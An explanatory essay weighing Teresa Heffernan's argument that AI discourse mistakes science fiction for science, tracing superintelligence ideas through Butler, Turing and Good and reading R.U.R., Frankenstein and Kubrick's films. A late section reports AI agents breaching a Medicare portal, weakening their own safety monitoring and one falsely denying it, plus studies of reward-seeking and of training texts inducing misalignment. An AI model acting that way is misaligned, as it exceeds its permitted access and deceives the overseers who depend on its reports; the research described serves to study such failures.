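# Teresa Heffernan's argument that AI and robotics confuse science fiction with science

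## What does Heffernan argue, and what prompted it?

Teresa Heffernan is a professor of English at Saint Mary's University in Halifax, Nova Scotia, who studies how people in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics use science fiction. She argues that companies, journalists and researchers treat fictional machines, such as the talking computer in *Star Trek*, as descriptions of real future machines. She calls this a literal reading. A literary critic would instead treat the machine as a metaphor for something else, such as factory labour, and ask what the author meant. Heffernan thinks literal readings mislead the public, draw attention away from harm the industry is already doing, and miss the meaning of the stories.

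Heffernan argues most fully in her essay *Orga is not Mecha* (2023) that the idea of a superintelligent machine turning on its makers comes from fiction, and that the people raising the alarm offer fiction instead of evidence. A superintelligent machine would outperform humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. The essay's title comes from Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, whose characters call machines "mecha" and living things "orga". Heffernan wrote it after a burst of public alarm about AI. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. People in the field use the term existential risk for the possibility that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe, and superintelligence is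 the cause they most often name.

### From apocalypse to robots

Heffernan studied stories about the end of the world before she turned to AI. In an interview for *In the Spotlight*, a series from CAPAS, a Heidelberg research centre on apocalyptic thought, she says she wrote her first book, *Post-Apocalyptic Culture* (2008), to explain a change in the meaning of "apocalypse". Older stories offered hope of a better world after the catastrophe, but since the 1950s the word has increasingly meant only the catastrophe. The book examines how novelists wrote once people had less faith in a meaningful end. Her second book, *Veiled Figures* (2016), starts from the word's original meaning, an unveiling, and follows three centuries of argument between East and West over veiled and unveiled women.

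Given that background, predictions of a superintelligence that would either destroy the world or renew it must have looked familiar to her. She told CAPAS that she began following such claims around the early 2000s, though a 2022 profile by Saint Mary's University dates her interest to 2010. According to the profile, it began when she read scientific journals and articles and found people citing fiction "like it was prophetic". To see the machines herself, she visited laboratories in Japan, Europe and America, stayed at a hotel staffed by robots, encountered a geminoid (a robot built as its owner's double), and interviewed researchers. She came back "more than a little skeptical".

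Heffernan then brought in other disciplines. The Cyborg Futures workshop met in Halifax on 31 March and 1 April 2017, as part of a project funded by Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, according to the report on the Lifeboat Foundation's *Cyborg Futures* page. The speakers included Vikram Chandra, a novelist who has worked as a programmer, and John Long, an evolutionary biologist who spoke about the gap between how evolution works and how the technology industry talks about it. Just before the workshop, Heffernan explained its purpose in Recursor.tv's *Cyborg Futures*. She said that computer scientists and engineers had mostly steered a technology that affects everyone, and that discussion of its ethics had been naive, largely because people assumed that whatever happened in fiction must now happen in science.

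An edited collection, also called *Cyborg Futures*, followed in 2019. In the abstract of its opening chapter, *Introduction*, Heffernan (2019) lists the forces that she thinks have shaped talk about AI: fiction, corporate and military interests, media hype, libertarian politics and transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits, including death, through technology.

Heffernan was due in Heidelberg as a fellow in the autumn of 2022, and hoped to finish a book there with the working title *Where Science Meets Fiction: AI and the Ethical Imagination*. The book does not seem to have appeared, so for now her case rests on essays, talks and interviews. She gave a public lecture in Toronto in February 2026, and the career note in its announcement, the Jackman Humanities Institute's *Where Artificial Intelligence and Fiction Meet* (2026), lists no book later than the 2019 collection.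 In the lecture she gave newer pairings of businessmen and authors, including Peter Thiel with J.R.R. Tolkien and Demis Hassabis with Douglas Adams.

### The argument in four steps

Heffernan does not number her steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Fiction works through figures of speech, so readers have to interpret it. A robot in a story is no more real than a talking lion. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which gave the world the word "robot", was about factories turning people into machines.
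2. People who build, sell and report on AI skip the interpreting. They take the story's machine as a preview of a real one.
3. A story that people read this way stops being fiction for them and becomes myth.
4. The myth then fills the place where evidence should be, and it serves the people who profit from the technology.

The third step in Heffernan's argument uses the critic Frank Kermode's definition of myth. In *The Sense of an Ending*, Kermode called myth "a fiction not consciously held to be fictive" and thought it dangerous for that reason. This definition is narrower than the everyday sense of a false belief or an old tale about gods, and it depends on how the reader treats the story. The same story can be fiction to one person and myth to another, and a fiction can become a myth without any change to its words if people forget that somebody made it up. Someone who cries over the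 robot child in the film *A.I.* is still treating the story as fiction if they know it is invented.

To prove this charge, Heffernan has to show that a belief about AI came from fiction and that the person who holds it no longer recognizes its source. Showing that the belief is wrong, or that a novelist had the idea first, is not enough. Her case therefore depends heavily on what Alan Turing and I. J. Good, two early writers on machines that surpass people, had been reading.

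The words Heffernan takes from Kermode also don't mention power. She gets that part of her argument from Plato, whose "noble lie" was a story for rulers to spread. A myth could serve nobody in particular, or serve the industry's critics, so the claim about who profits needs its own evidence. Part of Heffernan's evidence is a history of funding. The Extropy Institute, an early transhumanist group, had only about 300 members in 1994. Later, people with related ideas set up institutes with ties to leading universities and money from donors such as Thiel and Elon Musk. This history shows who paid, but not whether the donors gained by it, since a rich person might also fund such work out of fear.

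To support the fourth step, Heffernan also says that climate scientists spent decades gathering evidence and testing hypotheses, whereas in AI, fiction often takes the place of proof. She draws on the literary scholar Peter Brooks, who worries more generally that people have become too ready to accept stories as explanations of reality, and who thinks the dangerous stories are the ones nobody analyses.

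Heffernan places some of the blame on other scholars. She objects to Seo-Young Chu, whose book on science fiction and metaphor has a chapter that assumes people will one day share the earth with sentient robots. She also objects to Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who sorted 300 narratives about AI into broad hopes and fears, because they grouped fiction with non-fiction. The second objection seems a bit harsh, since a survey of what people hope and fear has some reason to include both, but it shows how strictly she wants the two kept separate.

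### Star Trek, Star Wars and SciFutures

*Why Technoscience Needs Fiction*, an earlier and shorter piece by Heffernan from about 2018, gives the clearest examples of the habit of confusing science fiction with science. Amit Singhal, a former vice-president at Google, wrote that "my dream Star Trek computer is becoming a reality". Jeff Bezos told a conference in 2016 that talking to a computer had been a dream since the early days of science fiction and that it was coming true. Cynthia Breazeal, director of the Personal Robots Group at the MIT Media Laboratory, took inspiration from R2-D2 and C-3PO in *Star Wars* and concluded that social robots were at last about to enter people's homes. The firm SciFutures hires fiction writers to tell stories about "preferred" futures for corporate clients, including Ford, Visa and Colgate.

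Heffernan treats these as one phenomenon, but they differ. Breazeal's remark is a fairly definite forecast that a certain kind of machine will soon appear in a certain kind of place. Singhal's is closer to an advertisement. It compares a product with something customers already love, and would work just as well on customers who knew *Star Trek* was fiction. SciFutures is outright marketing. Its writers know they are inventing, so for them the story is not a myth in Kermode's sense, though it may become one if the audience forgets who commissioned it. The firm is good evidence that companies use fiction commercially, but weak evidence that anyone confuses it with science.

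Bezos is an awkward case for Heffernan because the prediction came true, and people now talk to computers. She told Saint Mary's University that the whole point of fiction is that "it doesn't come true", which is wrong as a statement about gadgets. She seems to mean that the computer in *Star Trek* is part of a story about who counts as human and what sort of world people want to live in, and that buying a speaker doesn't answer those questions. In the 2018 essay, she writes that the literal approach "shuts down the ethical potential of fiction". On this reading, Bezos can be right about the device and still have missed what the story is about. But the complaint is then about what is lost when fiction is taken literally, and it gives no reason to doubt the next forecast.

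Much of the remaining overlap between science fiction and robotics comes from inspiration rather than prediction, as when a designer gives a robot R2-D2's beeps. DeFalco, in *Reading Robots*, notes that robot designers frequently cite *Star Wars*, Isaac Asimov's novels and Pixar films as sources for how their machines look and behave.

The historian Jill Lepore makes a complaint similar to Heffernan's about technology leaders and their favourite stories in an interview with Kane (2026), *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*. A blogger at Velcro City who followed Heffernan's Heidelberg talk warned in *artificial intelligence and the (post-)apocalyptic imaginary* that veterans of AI debates might not find much new in the talk.

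### How often computer scientists cite science fiction

A few quotations from famous people cannot show how common the habit is. But Heffernan started from something she noticed in scientific journals, and other researchers have counted instances of it there.

In *Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature*, Mubin, Wadibhasme and colleagues (2019) searched the full text of the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library for 18 well-known robots from films and television. Each robot was either in Carnegie Mellon University's Robot Hall of Fame or near the top of a list compiled by Internet Movie Database users. The researchers read each result to see how the publication used the robot. They found 121 relevant mentions in 102 publications dated from 1973 to 2017, a little over two publications a year. Philosophical papers mentioned the robots more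 often than technical ones did, and most mentions were neutral or utopian in tone.

Jordan, Mubin and colleagues got a similar result in a companion study, *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018). They searched 5,812 papers from the main conference on human-computer interaction for six science fiction terms and found 175 references in 83 papers, about 1.4 per cent of the papers searched.

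Neither count is much evidence of whether the authors were reading science fiction literally. The closest thing to a test is a dissertation by Jordan (2019), *A Meta-Study and Content Analysis of Science Fiction in Computer Science Research*. Jordan found 1,647 papers containing the phrase "science fiction" in the library of the IEEE, the engineers' society, drew 500 at random and coded the purpose of each reference. In 135 of them (27 per cent), the authors discussed turning something from science fiction into reality, or close to it. Another 126 (25 per cent) brought in an idea or device from science fiction. A second rater checked 125 of the papers, and the two agreed on the purpose of the reference well enough for tentative conclusions.

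The 27 per cent is a sizeable group and the one closest to Heffernan's target. But it is a share only of papers that mention science fiction, which Jordan calls a niche topic in computer science, and three-quarters of the 500 papers used the phrase exactly once. Talk of making fiction real was also the most common use in papers presenting something their authors had built. The coding does not distinguish between claiming to have built something from a film and claiming that the film shows what is coming.

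The habit is uncommon in the research literature, and much of it looks more like borrowing ideas from fiction than treating fiction as prediction. But the counts miss ideas that researchers absorb from novels and never cite. All three searches also end before the current boom, and none covers speeches, press coverage or company blogs, where Heffernan finds most of her examples. The dissertation gives her some support, since the papers it studied cited films more often than books. *Star Trek* appeared in 28 of the 500 papers, compared with four for *R.U.R.* Jordan suggests that scientists may be moving away from written science fiction that needs interpreting.

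The cheerful tone that Mubin and colleagues found is harder to reconcile with her argument. It fits the 2018 essay, where the people quoting *Star Trek* are all looking forward to the future it depicts, but it fits less well with the 2023 essay, where she attributes the trouble to stories about machines that take over.

### What Heffernan does not claim

Heffernan's 2018 essay grants that machine learning and robotics "have lots to offer", and asks only that their makers stop working in isolation from everyone the machines affect. She objects to taking science fiction literally, but she does not want scientists to leave fiction alone. One of the speakers she invited to Halifax, the roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh, imagines fictional scenarios based on the state of the science, and she agrees with Good's remark from the 1960s that it is sometimes worth taking science fiction seriously.

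In 2022 Heffernan told Saint Mary's University that when people in the field say technology is becoming more intelligent, they mean more storage, more data, faster computing and better algorithms, which have little to do with human intelligence. AI systems have become far more capable since then. Her confidence that superintelligence is fiction depends partly on her 2022 remark, though her argument about reading does not.

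## Is the idea of dangerous superintelligent machines borrowed from fiction?

Heffernan thinks it is. She traces the idea from Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) to Alan Turing, who cited the novel, then to the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, and on to the transhumanists and the institutes that study existential risk. She writes that "the source of Turing's and Good's speculations is fiction not science". The original texts support only part of this. Turing had read Butler, and Good knew some science fiction, but the reasons they gave for expecting machines to overtake people don't come from stories.

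### Butler's joke about machines

In Butler's *Erewhon*, the people have destroyed their machines for fear that machines would evolve and take over. After a long quarrel about whether to spare a type of mangle, a device for wringing out laundry, they settled on getting rid of everything invented in the previous 271 years. Heffernan takes the mangle as a sign that Butler found the fear absurd.

She is right about Butler's intentions. Some reviewers thought the chapters on machines mocked Charles Darwin, but Butler denied it. In Standard Ebooks' *Preface to Second Edition*, he called the chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" and said they were aimed at a different book, which he would not name. He did name it in a letter to Darwin, *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, where he called the machine theory "obviously absurd" and gave the target as "Butler's analogy". This was *The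 Analogy of Religion* (1736), a defence of Christianity by Joseph Butler. Samuel Butler wanted to show how easily a clever writer can make nonsense plausible.

Heffernan doesn't mention the letter, but it supports her argument. If Butler meant his argument as an example of bad reasoning, anyone who took it as a forecast misread a joke. But Butler had no special authority on whether machines can overtake people. In the same letter he called himself "utterly incapable" of forming a worthwhile opinion on a scientific subject.

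The idea did not begin in a novel, either. Butler recalled in the *Preface to the Revised Edition* (Standard Ebooks) that the first part of *Erewhon* he wrote was "Darwin among the Machines", a newspaper article published in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of the subject, goes back further, to an 1860 passage by the botanist Asa Gray that may be the first in print to compare biological evolution with the evolution of technology. The history that Heffernan starts with a novel therefore drew on the scientific theory of evolution.

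### What Turing took from Butler

Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* lists *Erewhon* in its bibliography. Heffernan quotes the paper's remark that machines will "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". But Turing's sentence opens with "We may hope", so he was stating an ambition rather than giving a warning.

The remark comes at the end of a section on learning machines. Turing proposed to write a program that simulated a child's mind and then educate it. He compared this process to evolution, with the structure of the child machine as the hereditary material, changes in the machine as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. This resembles Butler's conceit, though in Turing's version a person does the selecting.

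The idea of the learning machine has a better-documented source than Butler. In *Can machines think?*, Gonçalves traces it to a dispute between Turing and the physicist Douglas Hartree. Gonçalves finds no mention of machine learning in Turing's work before November 1946, when a newspaper interviewed both men about a computer Turing was designing. Hartree said the machine would always need a great deal of thought from its operator. In a lecture the following February, Turing accepted that computers so far had only carried out instructions, but asked whether they always had to. He said a machine that could alter its own instructions could learn from experience. In a 1949 book, Hartree quoted Ada Lovelace's view that Charles Babbage's proposed computer could not originate anything, and Turing answered them both in 1950.

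The dispute with Hartree explains why Turing wanted machines to learn, but not why he expected them to take control. He made that prediction in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme in Manchester. Turing thought that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip people. He added that they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he concluded, and compared this to what happens in *Erewhon*.

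The "therefore" in that sentence is based on the machines' speed, immortality and ability to converse with each other. The reference to Butler comes afterwards as a comparison, and deleting it would not weaken the argument.

Turing's argument is rather thin either way, because he gave no reason why a machine cleverer than people would want control or manage to get it. He mentioned Butler's *Erewhon* at exactly this point, and a defender of Heffernan could say that his listeners accepted the claim because of the story. She could also point to how the passage was later quoted. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran an early AI-risk organisation, included it in a timeline of ideas about AI risk in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), but ended the quotation at "take control" and left out *Erewhon*. He was probably only shortening the quotation, but the omission is a small example of the forgetting that,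 on Frank Kermode's definition, turns a fiction into a myth.

Heffernan calls Turing overly literal. In *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, Gonçalves (2024) argues that Turing's critics are the ones who read too literally, because they miss the irony in the 1950 paper and treat a thought experiment as a practical test. Turing's friend Robin Gandy remembered him reading parts of that paper aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle. Given that sense of humour, Turing may well have known that *Erewhon* was a satire and mentioned it on the radio partly for fun.

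Heffernan's 2022 article about Turing dates the term "artificial intelligence" to 1958, but John McCarthy and three colleagues had already used it in their 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The mistake does not affect her argument about fiction.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Good set out his argument in a lecture at an IBM laboratory in December 1958, eight years before the paper that Heffernan cites. In the printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) said that a good enough machine could "be put to work designing an even better machine", at which point an "explosion" would occur. He thought the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

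Good mentions no stories in the lecture, and his references are to work on neurons, statistics and computing. He also wrote of a "critical size" below which a mechanical brain would not be much use. The phrase sounds like nuclear physics, and Turing had compared minds to an atomic pile in 1950.

The better-known version is Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It runs as follows:

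1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
5. The first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

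The argument also assumes that somebody can build the machine, a premise Good did not list. He supported it with estimates of the number of neurons in the brain and the cost of imitating them. He thought it "fairly probable" that engineers who could build a machine of ordinary human intelligence could build an ultraintelligent one for double the money, but he gave no evidence for that figure.

The step from better machines to an explosion is also less certain than Good's word "unquestionably" suggests. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, progress could slow down even with cleverer machines doing the work. Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, later framed this as a question about how intelligence grows when it is used to produce more intelligence, and called it an open problem. Good's premises may be wrong, but they are claims about design, cost and rates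 of progress, and none of them depends on fiction.

Good's remark that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously" comes just after his argument for an intelligence explosion. He had noticed that hardly anyone outside science fiction was discussing the question of control. The only story in his discussion counts against the explosion, because in it a machine refuses to design a better machine so that it won't lose its job. Good treated this as an objection and answered that the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

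Good also knew that it was a story. A few paragraphs later he wrote that his remarks might seem fanciful but deserved emphasis "outside of science fiction". By Kermode's definition, Good is a poor example of someone in the grip of a myth, because he explicitly separated fiction from forecast. Some of the influence also ran from science to fiction. Heffernan herself reports that Stanley Kubrick consulted Good while making *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the film with the murderous computer HAL 9000.

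### From the Extropians to the institutes

The later part of Heffernan's history is mostly about people and money. She describes the Extropians of the 1990s as a male-dominated group with secret handshakes, new names and a belief in freezing the dead for later revival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom broke with them in 1998 and founded the World Transhumanist Association. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, initially with money from the futurist James Martin. It closed in April 2024. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute were founded after 2005. Heffernan places the Future of Life Institute at MIT, but it is an independent non-profit co-founded by the MIT professor Max Tegmark.

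Heffernan writes that literal readings of fiction inspired the Extropians, but she doesn't name a story that any of them read this way. Her closest evidence concerns James Hughes, who founded another institute with Bostrom and writes about "sentient robots" and "uplifted animals" as likely descendants of humanity. Both are familiar from science fiction, but Hughes was asking whether it might be good for such descendants to eclipse humanity. He was not warning about extinction.

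She could have made more of Vernor Vinge, a science fiction novelist and computer scientist who helped spread the idea of superhuman intelligence by popularising the term "singularity" for its arrival. But in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge credited the word to a conversation involving the mathematician John von Neumann and quoted Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

Heffernan quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the people who raised the alarm in 2023, as saying that there are very few examples of a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent one. This brief argument from a handful of cases can be disputed, but it doesn't come from fiction.

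### Does it matter where the idea came from?

It is risky to trace an idea to an earlier book because the two are alike, as Butler knew. People assumed that his *Erewhon* owed its existence to *The Coming Race*, an 1871 novel. Butler replied that he had finished all but the last twenty pages and a few sentences before he saw even an advertisement for the other book, and that the many small similarities had surprised him too.

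Even if Heffernan is right and Turing first thought of machines taking control while reading *Erewhon*, Turing could still have been correct. Philosophers distinguish between how a person came by an idea and what justifies it. In 1932, the physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free*, a novel with atomic bombs in it, and the next year he conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Pointing to the novel would not have shown that chain reactions were impossible.

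The origin of a belief matters more when the believer has no other grounds for it, so Heffernan's best reply is that people turned to fiction because they had no evidence. This is a fair point about the early period. In 1950 Turing told his readers that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", and described two of his own paragraphs as "recitations tending to produce belief". Good wrote, without apology, that work at such an early stage called for a high proportion of speculation. In 1958 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or until 1988 at the latest.

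Nobody in the 1950s had evidence that such machines would be safe, either. There were no machines to test.

### Misbehaving machines in 2025 and 2026

By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. In June one of these agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In two further cases, which ABC News described in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this could be harmless over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

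These cases are observations of real systems, and they include deception and interference with oversight, two things that people worried about AI had predicted. They don't show that a superintelligent machine would wipe out humanity, and a list that a company chooses to publish gives little idea of how common such behaviour is.

Researchers have also tested where such behaviour comes from. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. They tested whether this teaches a model to please the grader at the expense of everyone else. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted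 one thing and its users or developers another. Versions from later in the run sided with the grader more often.

Fiction is an unlikely explanation for the change, because all the versions came from one run. They presumably started from the same model and the same novels and film plots, and the main difference between them was the amount of reinforcement learning. Stories might still have given the model a tendency that the training then strengthened, and the evidence comes from only one run of one model.

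Other researchers have tested whether text about badly behaved AI makes models behave badly. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on data containing varying amounts of text about AI. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its makers' intentions, increased misaligned behaviour. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment scores from 45 per cent to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect with documents that discussed a model's tendency to cheat for reward without showing how to do it.

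Neither experiment separates the effect of novels and films from that of other writing about AI. If the result does extend to fiction, it would support Heffernan's claim that stories about hostile machines do harm. But the stories would do that harm by making machines more dangerous, so nobody could dismiss the danger as merely fictional.

### Mathematics and human intelligence

Heffernan's doubts about superintelligence also rest on her 2022 remark that progress in AI has little to do with human intelligence. If she meant that such progress cannot produce original intellectual work, mathematical results from 2026 are hard to reconcile with her view. The AI model Fable helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is very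 quick to check and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of efficient computation. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

Heffernan could reply that the machines still don't think as people do. She may be right, but Good's definition is about what a machine can do, and a machine could meet it by methods quite unlike a mathematician's.

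Heffernan could reply more strongly that the work AI does well tends to be work that a computer can check. For example, a computer can check a proof, so an AI system can make many attempts and identify one that succeeds. Much intellectual work has no such test. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They still call the technology transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly.

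The chasm matters for Good's argument because designing a better AI is partly open-ended work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The better of the two achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. Superintelligence in the full sense does not exist yet, and finding out how far off it is now takes measurement, not literary history.

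### A machine does not have to feel anything to be dangerous

Much of Heffernan's essay concerns sentience, the capacity to feel. She stresses that the robot boy in *A.I.* performs love without feeling it, and that a corporation cannot turn a machine ("mecha") into a living being ("orga"). Kubrick told an interviewer in 1970 that most advanced computer theorists thought a machine cleverer than people would inevitably develop love, hate and envy.

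The arguments about risk don't depend on machines having feelings or consciousness. Good defined his machine by its intellectual abilities and listed whether a machine could feel pain separately, among the ethical problems. When Turing described training a machine by reward and punishment, he noted that his definitions "do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine". A chess program can beat someone without wanting to win. Similarly, the agent breached the Medicare portal whether or not it was conscious.

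Anyone who warns about superintelligence has to show that a machine could pursue a harmful goal effectively and that people might fail to stop it. Those are claims about behaviour, so they could be true even if Heffernan is right that machines will never feel anything. Her point about sentience counts against writers who want rights for robots, because the usual reason for giving a robot moral protection disappears if it cannot suffer.

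## How does Heffernan read the stories themselves?

When Heffernan reads a story about a machine, she asks what the machine stands for in human life. She doesn't expect a single answer. She wrote in her 2018 essay that fiction cannot be "forced into a singular future", and she gives more than one interpretation of the film she discusses at greatest length. Still, she keeps returning to two subjects: companies that treat people as machinery, and people who cannot accept death.

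### Factory labour in *R.U.R.*

In Čapek's play, old Rossum wants to dethrone God by creating people, and produces only short-lived monsters. Young Rossum, an engineer, throws out everything a worker doesn't need and so invents the robot. Harry Domin, who runs the company that sells the robots, promises an end to poverty and toil. Instead the owners grow rich, workers lose their jobs, governments buy robots as soldiers, and the robots turn on humanity. Heffernan reads the play as an attack on the idea that faster and cheaper production is progress. She compares Domin with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has written about AI "increasing abundance". (She dates the play's publication to 1921, but it came out in 1920 and reached the stage the next year, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Prove You're Not a Robot*.)

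Čapek would have agreed with much of this. In 1935 he read that a Moscow studio had made a film in which mechanical robots trample the world. He protested in a newspaper column, published in English as Čapek (1996), *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself*. He refused "with outright horror" any responsibility for the idea that machines could replace people. He had meant the play as a protest against "the mechanical superstition of our times".

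But Čapek also insisted that his robots were not mechanical. He was thinking of biochemistry and gave them bodies made of an invented organic substance in which life could develop. He wrote that they find fulfilment only when they acquire souls. This complicates Heffernan's account of the ending, where hope returns along with love, tears and laughter, "none of which can be mechanically computed". She doesn't mention that the lovers are robots. Her reading still holds if robots stand for workers, because the scene then shows people recovering what the factory took from them, but in the literal plot a manufactured being does come to life.

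Other critics have made more of that. Kinyon (1999), in *The Phenomenology of Robots*, argues that the robots become human by facing death. Their leader, Radius, refuses to work and says he would rather go to the stamping mill, where defective robots end up. He declares that he wants to be lord of humans, and complains that robots make everything while people only give orders. Kinyon connects this to Hegel's idea that a master comes to depend on the slave who does the work. Radius then has the humans killed, which leaves nobody to recognise him as their lord. Labour matters in this reading too, but so does the desire for power, which would remain even if the robots no longer had to work. Čapek was unsure what his ending implied.

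In *R.U.R. and the Test of Time*, the computer scientist Susan Stepney (2020) took the opposite approach to Heffernan's. She set out to treat Čapek's robots as real robots and work out how their world functions. She found that there were 347,000 of them in a warehouse and that their price had fallen from $10,000 to $150 in 15 years. But she also found that the heroine has a human maid, even though the robots are supposed to end drudgery, and that the island still depends on boats and telegrams perhaps 50 years in the future. Since nothing had changed except the robots, Stepney concluded that Čapek had meant them as metaphors after all.

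So her careful literal reading led her to roughly the same position Heffernan started from. The executives who quote *Star Trek* may be mistaken mainly because they stop reading too soon.

### Grief in *Frankenstein*

Heffernan's reading of Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* is much shorter. She points out that Victor Frankenstein sets out to discover the secret of life after his mother's sudden death, and so reads the novel as the story of a man who cannot mourn. She adds that he spends his last days trying to kill his creature in order to "restore mortality to the world and save humanity".

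The first half of Heffernan's reading is convincing, but the second makes Frankenstein nobler than he is. By the time he chases the creature across the Arctic, it has killed his brother, his closest friend and his bride, and he mostly wants revenge. Heffernan also leaves out the creature's complaint that its maker abandoned it. The MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* puts the bad relationship between creator and creature at the centre of both *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.* That reading suits people who worry about AI, since it concerns what makers owe to what they make and what happens when they neglect that duty.

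### *Ex Machina*

Heffernan discussed Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2015) in her 2019 chapter "Fiction Meets Science". In the 2023 essay, she says the chapter pointed out the problems with literal readings of fiction and their influence on science. She also cites an ally, the political scientist Isabella Hermann, who has published a detailed reading of the film.

In the film, an entrepreneur called Nathan builds a robot, Ava, and brings in an employee, Caleb, to test how human she is. Ava makes Caleb fall in love with her, deceives both men and escapes. The roboticist Murray Shanahan, who advised Garland, liked that people could spend the rest of the evening arguing about whether Ava was conscious. Hermann (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, thinks that argument is good philosophy but a poor guide to risk. In her view, the danger is unnoticed software that manipulates people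 on behalf of companies and politicians. She reads Ava as a woman men have designed for their own pleasure, like the statue in the myth of Pygmalion.

Figurative readings don't settle much either. Hermann reports that some critics think the film attacks sexism, while others think it reinforces sexism. She also concedes that one part of the plot is worth taking literally. Nathan trains Ava on huge amounts of data about how people interact, and Hermann accepts that a system trained this way might learn to manipulate people.

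### Kubrick's advisers and HAL 9000

Heffernan's fullest reading contrasts *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which Stanley Kubrick directed, with *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001), which he spent years planning. She argues that Kubrick believed the AI researchers when he made *2001* but had learned not to by the time he worked on *A.I.*

Kubrick consulted Good and Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, for *2001*. Kubrick told an interviewer that he wanted to convey the reality of a world populated by intelligent machines, "as ours soon will be". The studio, MGM, promised that everything in the film could happen within three decades. Boeing, General Electric and other companies supplied props and expertise in exchange for product placement. IBM withdrew its support when it learned that HAL was a murderer.

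Heffernan describes a loop in which fiction inspired the scientists, the scientists inspired HAL, and HAL inspired more scientists. The first link is weak, because Good's argument for an intelligence explosion didn't depend on any story. The second is solid, because Kubrick himself said what he had taken from computer theorists. For the third, Heffernan cites a 2018 talk by David Stork, who asked whether anyone could now design a computer to match or surpass HAL. The roboticist Alan Winfield, whom DeFalco quotes, goes further and calls robotics "a science born out of fiction". But an engineer can measure a computer against HAL while knowing that HAL is fictional.

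Hermann cites a reading in which HAL represents organisations that cannot admit their own flaws and blame "human error" instead. It would be just as good a reading if nobody ever built a talking computer, which is what Heffernan means when she says that stories don't need to come true.

Heffernan calls the film "deeply ambiguous" and doesn't reduce it to its director's opinions. She contrasts it with the novel Arthur C. Clarke wrote alongside it, which is full of technical explanation. Clarke reportedly left the premiere in tears at the intermission, after an eleven-minute scene of an astronaut jogging. But if the film is that ambiguous, her claim that it takes machine evolution seriously rests largely on Kubrick's interviews and MGM's publicity.

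### A robot who believes in Pinocchio

Kubrick bought the rights to Brian Aldiss's short story "Super-Toys Last All Summer Long" in the early 1970s. By the time he was developing the film in the 1980s, AI had fallen short of what was promised, and scientists largely agreed about the greenhouse effect. He again invited AI researchers to advise him, including Hans Moravec, whose book *Mind Children* imagines human minds moving into robots that flourish long after people have gone. But this time he wanted a fairy tale and thought of calling it *Pinocchio*. Kubrick hated the treatment Clarke wrote. After Kubrick died in 1999, Steven Spielberg made the film from his notes and artwork.

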